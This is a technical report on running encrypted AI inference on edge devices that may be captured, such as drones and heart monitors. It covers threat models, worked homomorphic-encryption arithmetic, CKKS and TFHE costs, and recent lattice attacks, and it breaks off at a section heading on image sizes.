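# Encrypted AI inference on devices that may be captured: speed limits and where the keys are held

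## What is encrypted inference, and what can a captured device give away?

Encrypted inference is the running of a trained AI model on data that the computer doing the work cannot read. Inference means using a model after training. Given a photograph, for example, a model might return the label "truck" and a box drawn around the truck. The output depends on the model's weights, the numbers (often many millions) that training has fixed. An ordinary computer needs the photograph, the weights and the label in readable form. Cryptographic methods can remove that need, but they take much more time, memory and bandwidth, and researchers have developed them mainly for customers who use a model on somebody else's server. Edge devices, which are computers that work in the field near their sensors, are a harder case because they have limited power, memory and connectivity, and some are captured.

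Suppose a small drone with a camera. An object detector on its onboard computer picks out vehicles, a radio reports them to a base, and the drone belongs to a fleet of forty. One afternoon a motor fails over hostile ground and the drone comes down in soft grass with its electronics still working. The people who find it can take it to a laboratory and keep it there as long as they like. Capture, in this report's sense, means just that: an adversary's lasting physical possession of a device, with time and equipment to examine it. (Ukrainian investigators have had Russian drones in this state, with nothing on the computer modules encrypted, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*.)

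### What a captor may want

A captured device holds five things of value to its captor: the model weights, the stored sensor data, the current output, the communication keys, and a way into the rest of the fleet.

*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), a study of attempts to read model weights out of hardware, treats the weights as valuable intellectual property because they cost money to produce. A manufacturer can leave out every interface for downloading them, but the device's power consumption and other physical signals can still leak information to an untrusted person who holds it. For a military operator, the money is probably a smaller concern than a captor using a working copy of the detector to test camouflage. The captor can repaint a truck until the detector no longer recognizes it, then use the same paint against the other thirty-nine drones.

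The most obvious thing a captured device can give away is its stored sensor data. In *UAS Cybersecurity*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) recommends that drone operators delete imagery, GPS history and flight telemetry after transferring them. The GPS history may matter more than the images because it can reveal the launch site. On a heart monitor, the equivalent data is the patient's recorded trace.

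The current output is the model's latest result, for example that three trucks were at a particular spot a minute ago. It loses most of its value within hours, but the labels also show what the operator was looking for, which stays true for longer.

With the communication keys, a captor can read radio traffic that those keys protect, including traffic recorded earlier if the operator has not been changing keys, and can send messages that appear to come from the drone. *Chained Attacks on Drone-Based Federated Learning* (Sabo, Alkharsh and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of impersonation on two clusters of small computers standing in for drones, one of ten Raspberry Pis and one of eight Nvidia Jetsons. The machines in each cluster were jointly training a model through a central server, which encrypted its connections and checked a cryptographic signature from every participant. The researchers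 knocked a machine off the wireless network with forged disconnection messages, then connected in its place using a copy of its credentials, and the server accepted the impostor. They assumed the credentials had been stolen rather than extracting them from hardware, so the experiment shows what an attacker can do with a stolen key but not how hard the key is to steal. A captor would not need to forge disconnection messages, because the real drone is already off the network. Once accepted by the server, an impostor can feed bad updates into the model that the whole fleet shares.

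Designers can contain this damage. *Quantum-Resilient, PUF-Based, and Anonymity-Preserving Authentication and Key Agreement Scheme for UAV Networks* (2026) gives each drone a secret derived from a physically unclonable function, a circuit whose manufacturing irregularities produce a response unique to that chip. The paper acknowledges that someone holding the genuine drone can run the circuit and recover the secret. But that secret reveals nothing about any other drone, and the ground station can put the captured one on a revocation list so that other drones reject its connections. The captured drone's credentials work until the operator notices the loss and revokes them, which may take time because a drone that stops transmitting may only be out of radio range.

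### The gap that ordinary encryption leaves

Security engineers usually speak of data in three states: at rest on a storage medium, in transit between systems, and in use. Conventional protection covers the first two, as Attoresi explains in *confidential computing* for the European Data Protection Supervisor. CISA likewise advises drone operators to encrypt stored and transmitted data, delete imagery after transfer, and remove the memory card before putting the drone away. This advice is sensible when the operator gets the drone back.

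Disk encryption scrambles the contents of the drone's storage chip, but the processor cannot run the detector on scrambled weights. At start-up the computer therefore decrypts the weights into working memory, where they stay while the detector runs, along with the latest camera frame and, usually, the disk key. If the captor finds the drone with its battery still connected, the disk is in effect unlocked. A drone that has lost power is better protected, provided the disk key is not also aboard, but a machine that starts up without anyone typing a password must either store the key or get it from elsewhere. Link encryption has the same weakness, because the drone must hold a key to communicate with the base.

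Designers of civilian systems face the same gap. Trieu, Javadi and Basilakis (2026) argue in *A Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning Framework for Edge Intelligence* that protection at the edge must run from the sensor through processing and transmission to analysis in the cloud, and they cite remote health monitoring as a case where the need is acute. Edge hardware makes this difficult. Sen and Dasgupta (2026) observe in *Trustworthy Edge AI* that such devices are often within an adversary's reach, which exposes them to tampering and key extraction, and that they seldom have the processing power, memory or energy for elaborate defences.

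Encrypted inference aims at data in use. Four techniques compete for the job or share it.

Homomorphic encryption (HE) allows calculation on encrypted data (ciphertexts) and gives an encrypted result. *SoK* (2025), a survey of privacy techniques for AI, distinguishes "somewhat" homomorphic schemes, which support only some calculations, from fully homomorphic ones (FHE), which support calculations of any length.

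In multi-party computation (MPC), several computers calculate a result together, each holding a share of the data that reveals nothing on its own. *Multi-Party Computation (MPC) and Threshold schemes*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes the aim as computing on everyone's inputs without anyone having to show their input to the others.

In functional encryption, each key reveals only the result of one function of the encrypted data. With such a key, a computer could determine whether an encrypted image contains a truck without being able to view the image. The result is unencrypted, whereas HE would produce another ciphertext.

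A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor, isolated from the rest of the device, that works on unencrypted data. It runs far faster than the cryptographic methods. But Attoresi warns that TEEs do not generally protect well against side channels (leaks through timing, power use or electromagnetic emission) or sophisticated physical attacks, both of which a captor is well placed to exploit.

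HE brings three types of key with it, and a short formula shows where each belongs. Brandão and Peralta (2026), in *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, define the property that makes encryption homomorphic roughly as follows. Let *f* be a function on ordinary data, here the detector, and let *F* be its counterpart on ciphertexts. Then for any input *p*,

Dec(*F*(Enc(*p*))) = *f*(*p*).

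Encrypting the photograph, running the encrypted version of the detector and decrypting the result gives the same label as running the detector directly. Enc uses the public key, which anyone may have. *F* uses the evaluation keys, which are large and also public. They let a computer calculate on ciphertexts but not read them. Dec needs the secret key, which lets its holder read every ciphertext made under it, including the photograph and the label. A captor who finds only the public and evaluation keys cannot use them to decrypt anything.

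### Three adversaries

Whether a system is secure depends on whom it is supposed to keep out, and three different kinds of attacker might try to get the drone's secrets.

An eavesdropper has access to the radio link but not to the machines at either end. Protocol designers tend to assume this adversary is powerful. *Securing Cross-Domain Internet of Drones* (2025), which describes a way for drones to authenticate one another, assumes the attacker can overhear, alter and replay every message on the public channel. The standard defense is good link encryption with authentication.

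A curious server operator runs the model correctly for somebody else but reads whatever passes through the machine. Cryptographers call such a party "honest-but-curious" or "semi-honest". The review *Towards Efficient Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2025) finds that most studies in the field assume this kind of adversary. Fewer consider a malicious party that departs from the protocol, even though the review calls that the more realistic threat. Researchers favor the semi-honest assumption because protocols designed for it usually run faster. *OptiPrime* (2026), which combines HE with MPC, still calls the two-party honest-but-curious model "standard".

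A captor has the device itself and need not follow any protocol. They can open the case, probe the chips, feed the camera pictures of their own choosing and repeat the experiment thousands of times. *Securing Cross-Domain Internet of Drones* considers an attacker who can clone a captured drone or read its memory, but it is about authentication. Papers on encrypted inference assume different threats. *Cerium* (2025), a system for running large models under FHE on several graphics processors, protects the user's query without requiring trust in the server's hardware or software. That is a strong guarantee, but it excludes three things: theft of the model through its outputs, information that leaks through the size and structure of the computation, and wrong results from a malicious server. Those exclusions may be acceptable to a cloud customer, but they matter more when a drone is captured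 in working order, because the captor can collect as many outputs as they want.

The proofs give some protection against a captor. The security theorem of *FESC* (2026), a system for long inputs, covers a corrupted client as well as a corrupted server. A client that follows the protocol learns its own output and some public quantities, such as message sizes and timing, but nothing else about the server's model. A captor who merely operated a captured client would therefore not obtain the weights that way. But the theorem assumes "static" corruption, meaning that the adversary chooses its victim before the protocol starts. A drone captured mid-mission is corrupted after the protocol has started, which cryptographers call adaptive corruption. Brandão and Peralta require anyone who submits a threshold scheme (one that divides a secret key among several holders) to argue that it withstands adaptive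 corruption.

An eavesdropper may record ciphertexts for months without being able to read them. If they later capture a device that holds the secret key, they can decrypt everything they recorded, unless the operator has been changing keys and destroying the old ones.

### Three roles for the device

The drone can take part in encrypted inference as the client, as the evaluator, or as both.

When the device is the client, it encrypts each camera frame, sends the ciphertext to a server that runs the detector, and decrypts the labels that come back. Nearly all the research assumes this arrangement. *EncFormer* (2026) calls it the standard pattern, with the secret key held on the client's side so that decryption happens only there. In *FHEON* (2025), the server keeps its weights unencrypted and only the client can read the result. The arrangement suits an operator who must borrow computing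 power from a commercial cloud or an ally. It also suits the wearable heart monitor that Trieu and colleagues describe, which sends encrypted readings to a hospital's server. The server operator cannot see the images, and a captor cannot get the weights from the device because they are stored on the server. But the captor does get the secret key, and can use it to decrypt any frames and labels they obtain that were encrypted under it.

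As evaluator, the drone computes on data it cannot decrypt. Suppose it must look for particular vehicles without revealing the list of vehicles if it is captured. The base encrypts the list and keeps the secret key. The drone carries the encrypted list with the public and evaluation keys, compares camera images against the list, and radios back an encrypted score for the base to decrypt. The weights could be encrypted in the same way; *FHEON* mentions this as a possible extension but does not pursue it. This is the role that protects the list or the weights from a captor, but it has two limits. The camera still takes unencrypted images, which stay exposed unless the drone encrypts each frame and erases the original. The drone also cannot act on the score, because it cannot decrypt it.

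A drone that has lost its radio link and must steer by what it sees has to do every step itself. It encrypts the frame, runs the detector on the ciphertext and decrypts the label, so the secret key is aboard with everything it can decrypt. Encryption can still keep out an attacker who controls only part of the machine, such as malicious code in the vision processor when the key sits in a separate chip. But a captor has all the parts, so the encryption protects the data only as well as the drone protects the key. Disk encryption also depends on protecting a key, and it needs only a tiny fraction of the computation.

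### Deadlines

A device usually needs to act alone because it has a deadline, the longest delay between input and output that still leaves the output useful. The deadline depends on the task and can be calculated in simple cases. For example, a drone flying at 15 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 22.5 metres to stop (the square of the speed, divided by twice the deceleration). If its detector can make out a branch at 30 metres, the drone has 7.5 metres, or half a second, before it must brake. Taking the picture, running the model and giving the command must all fit into that time, as must the radio trip there and back if another machine evaluates or decrypts.

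Average speed is a poor guide to whether a system meets a deadline. A server that processes a thousand encrypted images together in 100 seconds averages a tenth of a second per image. But if all the results come out at the end of the batch, each one misses the deadline for the branch by more than a minute and a half.

In Trieu and colleagues' tests and simulations of edge devices, FHE took roughly a thousand times as long to respond as differential privacy, a technique that adds noise during training and leaves inference running at close to its normal speed. They also list object detection in autonomous vehicles among the uses of their framework, which is hard to reconcile with that slowdown. A detector that needs 20 milliseconds on unencrypted data would need 20 seconds at a thousandfold slowdown, during which the drone flies 300 metres. If the same drone were counting cattle for a farmer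 who checks the totals in the evening, 20 seconds per picture might be fast enough.

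## How does a computer run a neural network on data it cannot read?

A neural network repeatedly multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, and passes each sum through a simple non-linear function called the activation. The most common activation, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Multiplication and addition make up nearly all of the arithmetic, so a computer that can do both on encrypted numbers can already do most of an object detector's computation, but the activations are harder to compute.

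### A scheme small enough to do by hand

Take a secret key *s* = 5 and do all arithmetic modulo 1000, which means keeping only the last three digits. To encrypt the number 2, the client multiplies it by a scale of 100, picks a random number *a* = 37 and a small random error *e* = 1, and computes

*b* = *a*·*s* + 100·2 + *e* = 185 + 200 + 1 = 386.

The ciphertext is the pair (37, 386). To decrypt it, the client subtracts *a*·*s* from *b*, which leaves 201, then divides by the scale and rounds to 2. Encrypting 3 with *a* = 58 and an error of −2 gives (58, 588).

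Somebody without the key adds the two pairs, number by number, and gets (95, 974). The client computes 974 − 95·5 = 499, divides by 100 and rounds to get the sum, 5. The secret is also 5, but only by coincidence. Whoever did the addition learned neither the two numbers nor their sum.

The error, which cryptographers call noise, is in the last two digits of the number left after the client subtracts *a*·*s*. Rounding removes it as long as it stays below 50 in either direction. The noise grows slowly with additions. For example, the sum of a hundred encryptions of zero, each with a noise of 1, decrypts to 1 instead of 0.

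Without noise the scheme would be worthless. Anyone who knew that (37, 385) encrypts 2 could subtract 200, divide by 37 and read off the secret. A real secret consists of hundreds or thousands of numbers instead of one, but school algebra copes easily with thousands of exact equations. A small error in every equation spoils that method, because the errors swell as the solver combines equations. (The toy is insecure in any case, since an attacker can try all thousand secrets.)

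Multiplication is harder. The decrypted values before rounding are 201 and 298, and their product is 59,898, where a noise-free calculation would give 60,000. That does not fit under a modulus of 1000, so suppose the client had started with a modulus of 1,000,000. The same two pairs are valid ciphertexts under it. The evaluator multiplies out (386 − 37*s*)(588 − 58*s*) without knowing *s* and keeps the three coefficients: 226,968, then 44,144, then 2,146. The client decrypts them as

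226,968 − 44,144·5 + 2,146·25 = 59,898.

The inputs were off by 1 and 2, but the product is off by 102 because the multiplication also multiplies each input's noise by the other input's scaled message. The scale has grown from 100 to 10,000. The evaluator can bring it back to 100 by dividing all three coefficients by 100 and rounding, which gives (2270, 441, 21). These decrypt to 590, or 5.9, which still rounds to the right answer, 6. But the noise is now 10, mostly from the rounding. The division also reduces the modulus from 1,000,000 to 10,000.

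The calculation cannot continue, because multiplying this 6 by even a 1 would need room for 60,000 and only 10,000 is left. A designer who knows in advance how many multiplications must be done in sequence can start with a large enough modulus. For longer calculations, the evaluator has to refresh the ciphertext, which is called bootstrapping.

Craig Gentry introduced the idea in 2009. The encyclopedia article *Homomorphic encryption* describes it as running the decryption procedure under encryption. In the toy scheme, decryption means computing *b* − *a*·*s* and rounding. The evaluator already has *a* and *b*. If the client also supplies an encryption of *s*, the evaluator can carry out both steps on ciphertexts and produce a new encryption of the same message. The rounding removes the old noise, so the new ciphertext has only the noise that this calculation added. The scheme must be able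 to evaluate its own decryption plus at least one more operation.

An evaluator that bootstraps therefore holds the secret key, but only encrypted under itself, so someone who captures the evaluator gets the key only in that form. Cryptographers know of no way to exploit this in the schemes people use, although they have to assume separately that encrypting a key under itself is safe.

### CKKS: thousands of numbers in one ciphertext

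CKKS, named after Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song, replaces each number in the toy example with a polynomial. *Latency-Optimal Adaptive Split Inference for Privacy-Preserving Cloud-Edge-End Collaboration* (Li, Zhang and Au, 2026) describes these polynomials as having *N* coefficients, where *N* (the ring degree) is a power of two and each coefficient is a whole number modulo *Q*. Arithmetic follows the rule *X*ᴺ = −1, so when multiplication produces a term with an exponent of *N* or more, the exponent drops by *N* and the sign flips. With *N* = 4, for example, *X*³ times *X*² is *X*⁵, which becomes −*X*.

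Packing is possible because a polynomial with *N* coefficients is fixed by its values at *N* suitable points, and adding or multiplying two polynomials adds or multiplies their values at each point. CKKS uses complex points in mirror-image pairs, and the value at one point in a pair determines the value at the other. A polynomial with 32,768 coefficients therefore has 16,384 independent slots, each holding one number, and a single ciphertext addition or multiplication operates on all of them at once.

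CKKS also treats noise differently from the toy example. The client multiplies its numbers by a large scale, perhaps 2⁴⁰, and decryption leaves the noise in the low-order digits instead of rounding it away. A neural network usually tolerates this noise, as it does the rounding error in ordinary computer arithmetic, but these digits can help an attacker who can collect decrypted results.

After each multiplication the evaluator rescales, as in the toy example. *Q* is a product of many primes, each about as large as the scale, and each rescaling uses up one of them. Engineers call the number of rescalings left the ciphertext's level. An 800-bit modulus made of 40-bit primes has twenty primes, which allow at most nineteen multiplications in sequence. Multiplications that don't depend on each other's results can share a level, so a layer with a million weights can use only one.

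CKKS can add, multiply and rotate. A rotation shifts every number by a chosen number of slots, and numbers that fall off one end reappear at the other. A programmer has to build the entire network from these three operations (Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi, 2026, *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption*).

### One layer, step by step

Suppose one neuron has four inputs, (1, 2, 0, 3), which the client has packed into a ciphertext. The evaluator knows the neuron's weights, (2, −1, 4, 1), and needs to multiply each input by its weight and add the products.

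1. It multiplies the ciphertext by the weights, slot by slot. The slots now hold (2, −2, 0, 3).
2. It rotates a copy by two places, giving (0, 3, 2, −2), and adds it to the original: (2, 1, 2, 1).
3. It rotates a copy of that by one place, giving (1, 2, 1, 2), and adds again: (3, 3, 3, 3).

Every slot now holds the answer, 3, and the evaluator has seen none of these numbers except the weights. If the neuron has a bias, including it takes one more addition.

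Each doubling of the number of inputs adds one rotation, so a neuron with 128 inputs needs seven. A dense layer with 128 such neurons would need 896 rotations if the evaluator handled them one at a time. Programmers reduce this number by splitting the weight matrix into its diagonals. For each *i* from 0 to 127, the evaluator rotates the input by *i* places, multiplies it by the *i*-th diagonal and adds the result to a running total. This takes 127 rotations and produces all 128 outputs together. Grouping the diagonals into 16 batches of 8 lets the evaluator share rotations between batches, which reduces the total to 22.

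All of this uses one level, and the multiplications take fairly little computation because the weights are unencrypted. If a drone's weights were encrypted to stop a captor from copying its detector, the drone would have to multiply ciphertexts by ciphertexts. Lim and colleagues list that operation and rotation as the most computationally demanding after bootstrapping.

The activation comes next, and ReLU is a problem because it compares a number with zero. CKKS has no comparison. Li and colleagues substitute a quadratic,

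σ(*z*) = (α*z*)² + *z*,

which takes one multiplication of ciphertexts and one addition. Training sets the value of α along with the weights. With α = 0.5, the neuron's output of 3 becomes 5.25, where ReLU would have left it at 3, and an output of −3 becomes −0.75 instead of 0. These are not good approximations to ReLU, and they do not need to be. The network trains with the quadratic in place from the start, so its weights suit it. An operator who wants to encrypt an existing detector without retraining it has to imitate ReLU closely, with a polynomial of much higher degree, and that uses several levels per activation.

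A dense layer and its quadratic activation together use at least two levels, so nineteen levels are enough for at most nine such pairs. Many detectors have dozens of layers, and Lim and colleagues find that bootstrapping often becomes the main bottleneck in deep networks. In CKKS, bootstrapping restores levels but uses a good part of them for its own calculation, and it does not remove the error already in the numbers.

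### TFHE: looking the answer up

A basic TFHE ciphertext, by contrast, holds one small whole number, typically of a few bits, and the evaluator bootstraps it constantly. Each bootstrapping can also apply any function to the number, including an exact ReLU, by looking up the result in a table.

The lookup works by multiplying a polynomial by a power of *X*, which shifts its coefficients. For a ReLU on whole numbers from −8 to 7, the evaluator prepares a table of sixteen results and writes it into the coefficients of a polynomial, repeating each result many times in a row. It then shifts the polynomial by *b* − *a*·*s*, the noisy scaled message, so that the matching result becomes the first coefficient. Noise makes the shift slightly too long or too short, but the first coefficient still comes from the right run of identical entries. The evaluator extracts this coefficient, which is an encryption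 of the table's result without the old noise.

The evaluator does not know *s*, so it cannot calculate the shift directly. In TFHE the secret is a string of bits, and the bootstrapping key contains an encryption of each one. For each bit in turn, the evaluator prepares a shifted and an unshifted version of the polynomial and uses the encrypted bit to select between them, without finding out which one it has selected. The secret has several hundred bits, so a single lookup takes several hundred selections.

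Tables also grow quickly with input size. A four-bit input needs 16 entries and a sixteen-bit input needs 65,536, so designers keep the numbers small or split them into digits. TFHE therefore suits networks that work with coarse whole numbers and make many decisions, while CKKS suits long vectors and smooth arithmetic. Another survey titled *SoK*, by Bian, Ma and colleagues (2026), covers more than 125 works on running programs under FHE. It divides systems along the same line, into those that process one value per instruction, those that process a whole vector, and hybrids that do both. Its tests of eight instructions and two complete programs produced no overall winner.

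### Where the cost comes from

A CKKS ciphertext is a pair of polynomials. With a ring degree of 32,768 and an 800-bit modulus, it takes

2 × 32,768 × 800 bits = 52,428,800 bits,

or about 6.6 megabytes. Its 16,384 slots would fit into 66 kilobytes as ordinary four-byte numbers, so encryption has made the data a hundred times larger, and that is with every slot in use. A color camera frame of 640 by 480 pixels has 921,600 values and fills 57 ciphertexts, about 370 megabytes in all. The client can send smaller ciphertexts if the evaluator has little to do before the first bootstrapping, and ciphertexts shrink as their levels run down.

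Ciphertext size grows faster than network depth. A deeper network needs more levels, which require a longer modulus. Lengthening the modulus at the same ring degree makes the secret easier to find, so the designer has to raise both together. Doubling the number of levels therefore roughly quadruples the ciphertext, to 26 megabytes in this example.

The evaluation keys are larger still. In the toy example, the product had a third coefficient, which multiplied *s*². Without a correction, ciphertexts would gain more parts with each multiplication. To reduce the ciphertext to two parts again, the evaluator needs an encryption of *s*², which the client supplies as an evaluation key. Multiplying that encryption by the third coefficient, 2,146, would also multiply its noise by 2,146, so the evaluator splits the number into its digits, 2, 1, 4 and 6, and uses separate encryptions of 1000*s*², 100*s*²,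 10*s*² and *s*². The noise stays small because no digit exceeds 9, but the key must contain an encryption for each digit position. Rotation needs a similar correction because shifting the slots also scrambles the secret that the ciphertext depends on, and each rotation distance needs its own key. Engineers call both corrections key switching.

Real schemes use a few very large digits. With three digits, each key contains at least three pairs of polynomials and takes up about 20 megabytes. The 128-neuron layer would need keys for its 22 rotations and one for multiplication, about 450 megabytes in total, compared with 66 kilobytes for its unencrypted weights. The keys do not fit in a processor's fast internal memory, so the processor must read them from main memory as the layer runs. At 50 gigabytes per second, just reading the rotation keys takes nearly 9 milliseconds. An evaluator with a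 full batch of inputs can spread the reading time over all of them, but this is little help to a drone that urgently needs a result for a single frame.

In January 2026, Pindado, Spendlhofer and colleagues concluded in *SoK of Private Deep Neural Network Inference with Approximate Fully Homomorphic Encryption* that running time and memory still limited encrypted inference to severely reduced models and datasets. Li and colleagues' system took about 17 minutes per small image, even with the work shared among the device, a nearby server and a cloud.

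Some of the waste comes from the fact that an evaluator cannot branch on hidden data. An ordinary detector saves effort all the time: it drops candidate boxes with low scores, skips multiplications by zero, and may stop early when the picture is plainly empty sky. An evaluator cannot tell that the sky is empty. If a program has to choose between results *x* and *y* according to a hidden bit *c*, the evaluator must work out both and then compute

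*c*·*x* + (1 − *c*)·*y*.

Loops have the same problem and must always run for the most rounds any input could need. Every frame therefore takes as much computation as the most demanding one. One benefit is that someone who captures the device can't learn anything about the encrypted picture from the evaluator's running time.

### What the secrecy rests on

The toy's noisy equations are a small version of a problem called learning with errors (LWE): given many pairs (*a*, *b*) in which *b* is *a*·*s* plus a small error, find *s*. Yun (2022), in *estimating the security of ring learning with errors rlwe*, describes LWE as the basis of many FHE schemes. In dimension 32,768, a public key built on plain LWE in the usual way would include a square table of about a billion random numbers. Ring-LWE, the variant with polynomials, replaces the table with one random polynomial of 32,768 coefficients.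 This polynomial structure also gives CKKS its slots.

No one has proved that Ring-LWE is hard. Designers estimate how many operations the best known attacks would need and choose *N* and *Q* so that the number is at least about 2¹²⁸. Until recently they also expected the problem to resist quantum computers. Pindado and colleagues, for example, still listed post-quantum security among the advantages of FHE.

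On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by one of its AI models, that solves certain problems on structured lattices in quasi-polynomial time. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and finding an LWE secret amounts to finding an unusually close or short point in one. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, wrote that Ring-LWE can no longer be considered hard for quantum computers, but that the algorithm is impractical even for someone who has a quantum computer.

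CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a panel of cryptographers, gives the running time as

*n* to the power poly(*k*)·log *n*,

where *n* is the ring degree and *k*, the rank, is the number of polynomials that make up the secret. For a fixed rank this is *n* to the power O(log *n*). The panel calls the scale of the attack "galactic". Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of what it needs against the smallest version of ML-KEM, the US standard for exchanging keys.

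But ML-KEM gains strength by raising the rank while keeping the ring degree *n* at 256, whereas HE normally keeps the rank at one and raises *n*, to 32,768 in the example above. Doubling *n* to 65,536 would double the exponent of an ordinary exponential attack. Under the new formula, the leading exponent is an unknown constant times the square of log₂ *n*, so the same doubling would raise it by only 14 percent, from 15² = 225 to 16² = 256 times that constant.

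It seems to follow from the formula that HE is more exposed than ML-KEM to future improvements of this algorithm, and that HE's designers would gain less by choosing larger parameters. CIRG's estimates of the resources an attack needs cover ML-KEM and its companion signature standard, ML-DSA, but not HE. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the algorithm has an advantage only at extremely large ring degrees, far above the 256 to 1024 used in the standards. Whether 32,768 is large enough is an open question. Ryan adds that the size of the modulus and of the errors also greatly affects whether an attack works, and CKKS has a far longer modulus than ML-KEM.

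A weakness in lattices can affect CKKS well before it affects the standards, as a claimed attack showed in 2024. That April, Yilei Chen announced a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for some versions of LWE. Smart worked through the consequences for HE in *Implications of the Proposed Quantum Attack on LWE*. A reply on the forum of the OpenFHE software library, under the heading *The Paper*, summed up the outcome: CKKS and its relatives BGV and BFV had a ratio of ring degree to modulus close to the one that Chen's algorithm could handle, while TFHE and Kyber (the design behind ML-KEM) did not. Chen withdrew the claim eight days after publication because two readers had independently found a bug in step 9, as Olejnik recounts in *Shockwaves in security community, but post-quantum cryptography not broken after all*. The same ranking may not apply to the 2026 algorithm, which works differently.

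The closest thing to a public statement from the HE industry is *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026). Shafi Goldwasser is a Turing Award winner and co-founder of Duality Technologies, which sells HE products. She argues that the attack would take astronomical resources to threaten systems now in use, which agrees with CIRG. She also advises choosing parameter sizes that leave a safety margin in case attacks improve. That advice is sound in general, but if she means the ring degree, increasing it adds little protection against this particular algorithm.

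Raising the rank might add more security. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a later update in which Aaronson says that the running time is exponential in a polynomial of the rank, so the damage to encryption depends strongly on whether anyone can improve that dependence. HE with a higher rank is possible in principle. *Homomorphic Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Stehling, 2024) studies how to convert Ring-LWE schemes to Module-LWE, the form that ML-KEM uses, with a fixed polynomial degree and security that rises with the rank. Ciphertexts would then consist of more polynomials, and multiplying them would produce more cross terms to remove.

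Aaronson expects post-quantum cryptography to fall back on unstructured LWE and accept larger keys. The change would probably slow CKKS much more than larger keys alone would, because without the ring there are no slots, and one operation could no longer process 16,384 values at once. TFHE would also be affected, because its bootstrapping keys use polynomials too, although its small ciphertexts are unstructured.

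### Attacks without a quantum computer

CIRG's first footnote mentions something separate: recent classical attacks on structured lattices that run in slightly subexponential time and build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. That hypothesis held that 3SAT, a standard logic puzzle with *n* yes-or-no variables, takes time exponential in *n*. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, report that algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic solve it in

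2 to the power O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*),

which is less than exponential, but only just.

The footnote names no paper, but it probably means work like *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), a derivation dated November 21 that lists ChatGPT as its author, "with a lot of prompting" from Smart. The method writes a Ring-LWE problem as a network of yes-or-no constraints and runs the new kind of solver on it. For a secret made of zeros and ones and a single ciphertext-like sample, the exponent of the running time is *nr*/√log(*nr*) times an unknown constant, where *r* is two more than the number of bits needed to cover the errors. At *n* = 32,768, with errors spread over sixteen values, *r* is 6. If the constant were 1, the attack would take about 2⁴⁷⁰⁰⁰ steps, more than the 2³²⁷⁶⁸ needed to try every such secret. The document rules out a practical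 crossover.

Another line of attack explicitly covers HE. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Han, Gao and Hu, 2026) gave a classical subexponential method for unstructured LWE with small errors, so using unstructured lattices does not avoid every new attack. In October, *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (Gao, Han and Hu, 2026) extended the approach to structured problems, including the public keys of BGV, BFV and CKKS. The algorithm recovers the secret one coefficient at a time. A guess *c* for a coefficient whose true value is *sᵢ* adds exactly (*c* − *sᵢ*)² to the squared length of a certain hidden vector, so the right guess makes that vector shortest. The attacker cannot see the vector but can estimate its length from a very long list of random lattice points, and the same list works for every coefficient.

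Building the list is the slow step, taking time of roughly 2 to the power *N*/(2 ln ln *N*). At *N* = 32,768 that is about 2⁷⁰⁰⁰, far above the 2¹²⁸ that designers aim for. Gao and colleagues say they have not shown any loss of security for the parameters in the standards, and the running time also suggests that nobody needs to change an HE system because of this algorithm.

### Ciphertexts that somebody keeps

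An adversary can copy encrypted data now and decrypt it later, once a practical attack exists. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that officials take quantum attacks seriously partly because some data collected now could still do damage in ten years. For HE, an attack of the kind Gao and colleagues describe would expose everything encrypted under a key, because it recovers the secret key from the public key. Changing keys often limits how much each successful attack reveals, but the adversary keeps any ciphertexts it has already copied.

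CIRG recommends hybrids, which combine schemes with different mathematical foundations so that an attacker has to break both. The HE computation cannot use a hybrid of this kind, because all HE schemes in practical use are based on lattices. An operator can still add ordinary link encryption with a hybrid key exchange, which an eavesdropper would have to break before reaching the HE ciphertexts. This does not protect against someone who captures the evaluator, because the evaluator has to remove the link encryption before it can compute on the HE ciphertexts.

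How much a future quantum attack matters depends on how long the data stays sensitive. A drone's report of three trucks will be worthless long before anyone builds a quantum computer that can break the encryption, but a patient's heart trace may stay sensitive for a lifetime. The encrypted weights aboard a captured drone fall between the two. They stay sensitive until the operator has retired every detector with similar weights.

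## How fast is encrypted inference on servers and purpose-built chips?

Encrypted inference will run slower on a device in the field than on a server, because a server has mains power, cooling and as much memory as its owner will pay for.

Google's HEIR compiler, which converts ordinary programs to run on encrypted data, comes with four small example models. Kun (2026), in *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project*, timed the simplest, a three-layer network that flags credit card fraud from 82 inputs. On one processor thread, it took 2.02 seconds under CKKS encryption and 0.52 milliseconds on unencrypted data, making the encrypted version nearly 4,000 times slower.

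This is about the easiest case for an encrypted neural network, because the inputs fit into one ciphertext, the weights are unencrypted, and the calculation is short enough to need no bootstrapping. The two-second figure also excludes sending the data, generating and uploading the keys, and half a second of preparation that the server does once per model. The first layer alone took about 1.2 seconds.

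The other three models need 60 to 90 GiB of memory. On the same single thread, a detector of unusual network traffic took 30 seconds, a recommender 5 minutes, and a ten-layer hotword detector 20 minutes. Hotword detectors wake a device when somebody says a set phrase, so 20 minutes is too slow for practical use.

Kun adds that colleagues ran the recommender in about 500 milliseconds on a single GPU (graphics processor) similar to Nvidia's H100, 600 times faster than on the CPU thread. The unencrypted model takes 10 milliseconds, so Kun reports a 50-fold slowdown. But 10 milliseconds is a CPU time, so the slowdown on equal hardware is larger if a GPU can run the unencrypted model faster.

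### Small pictures and large ones

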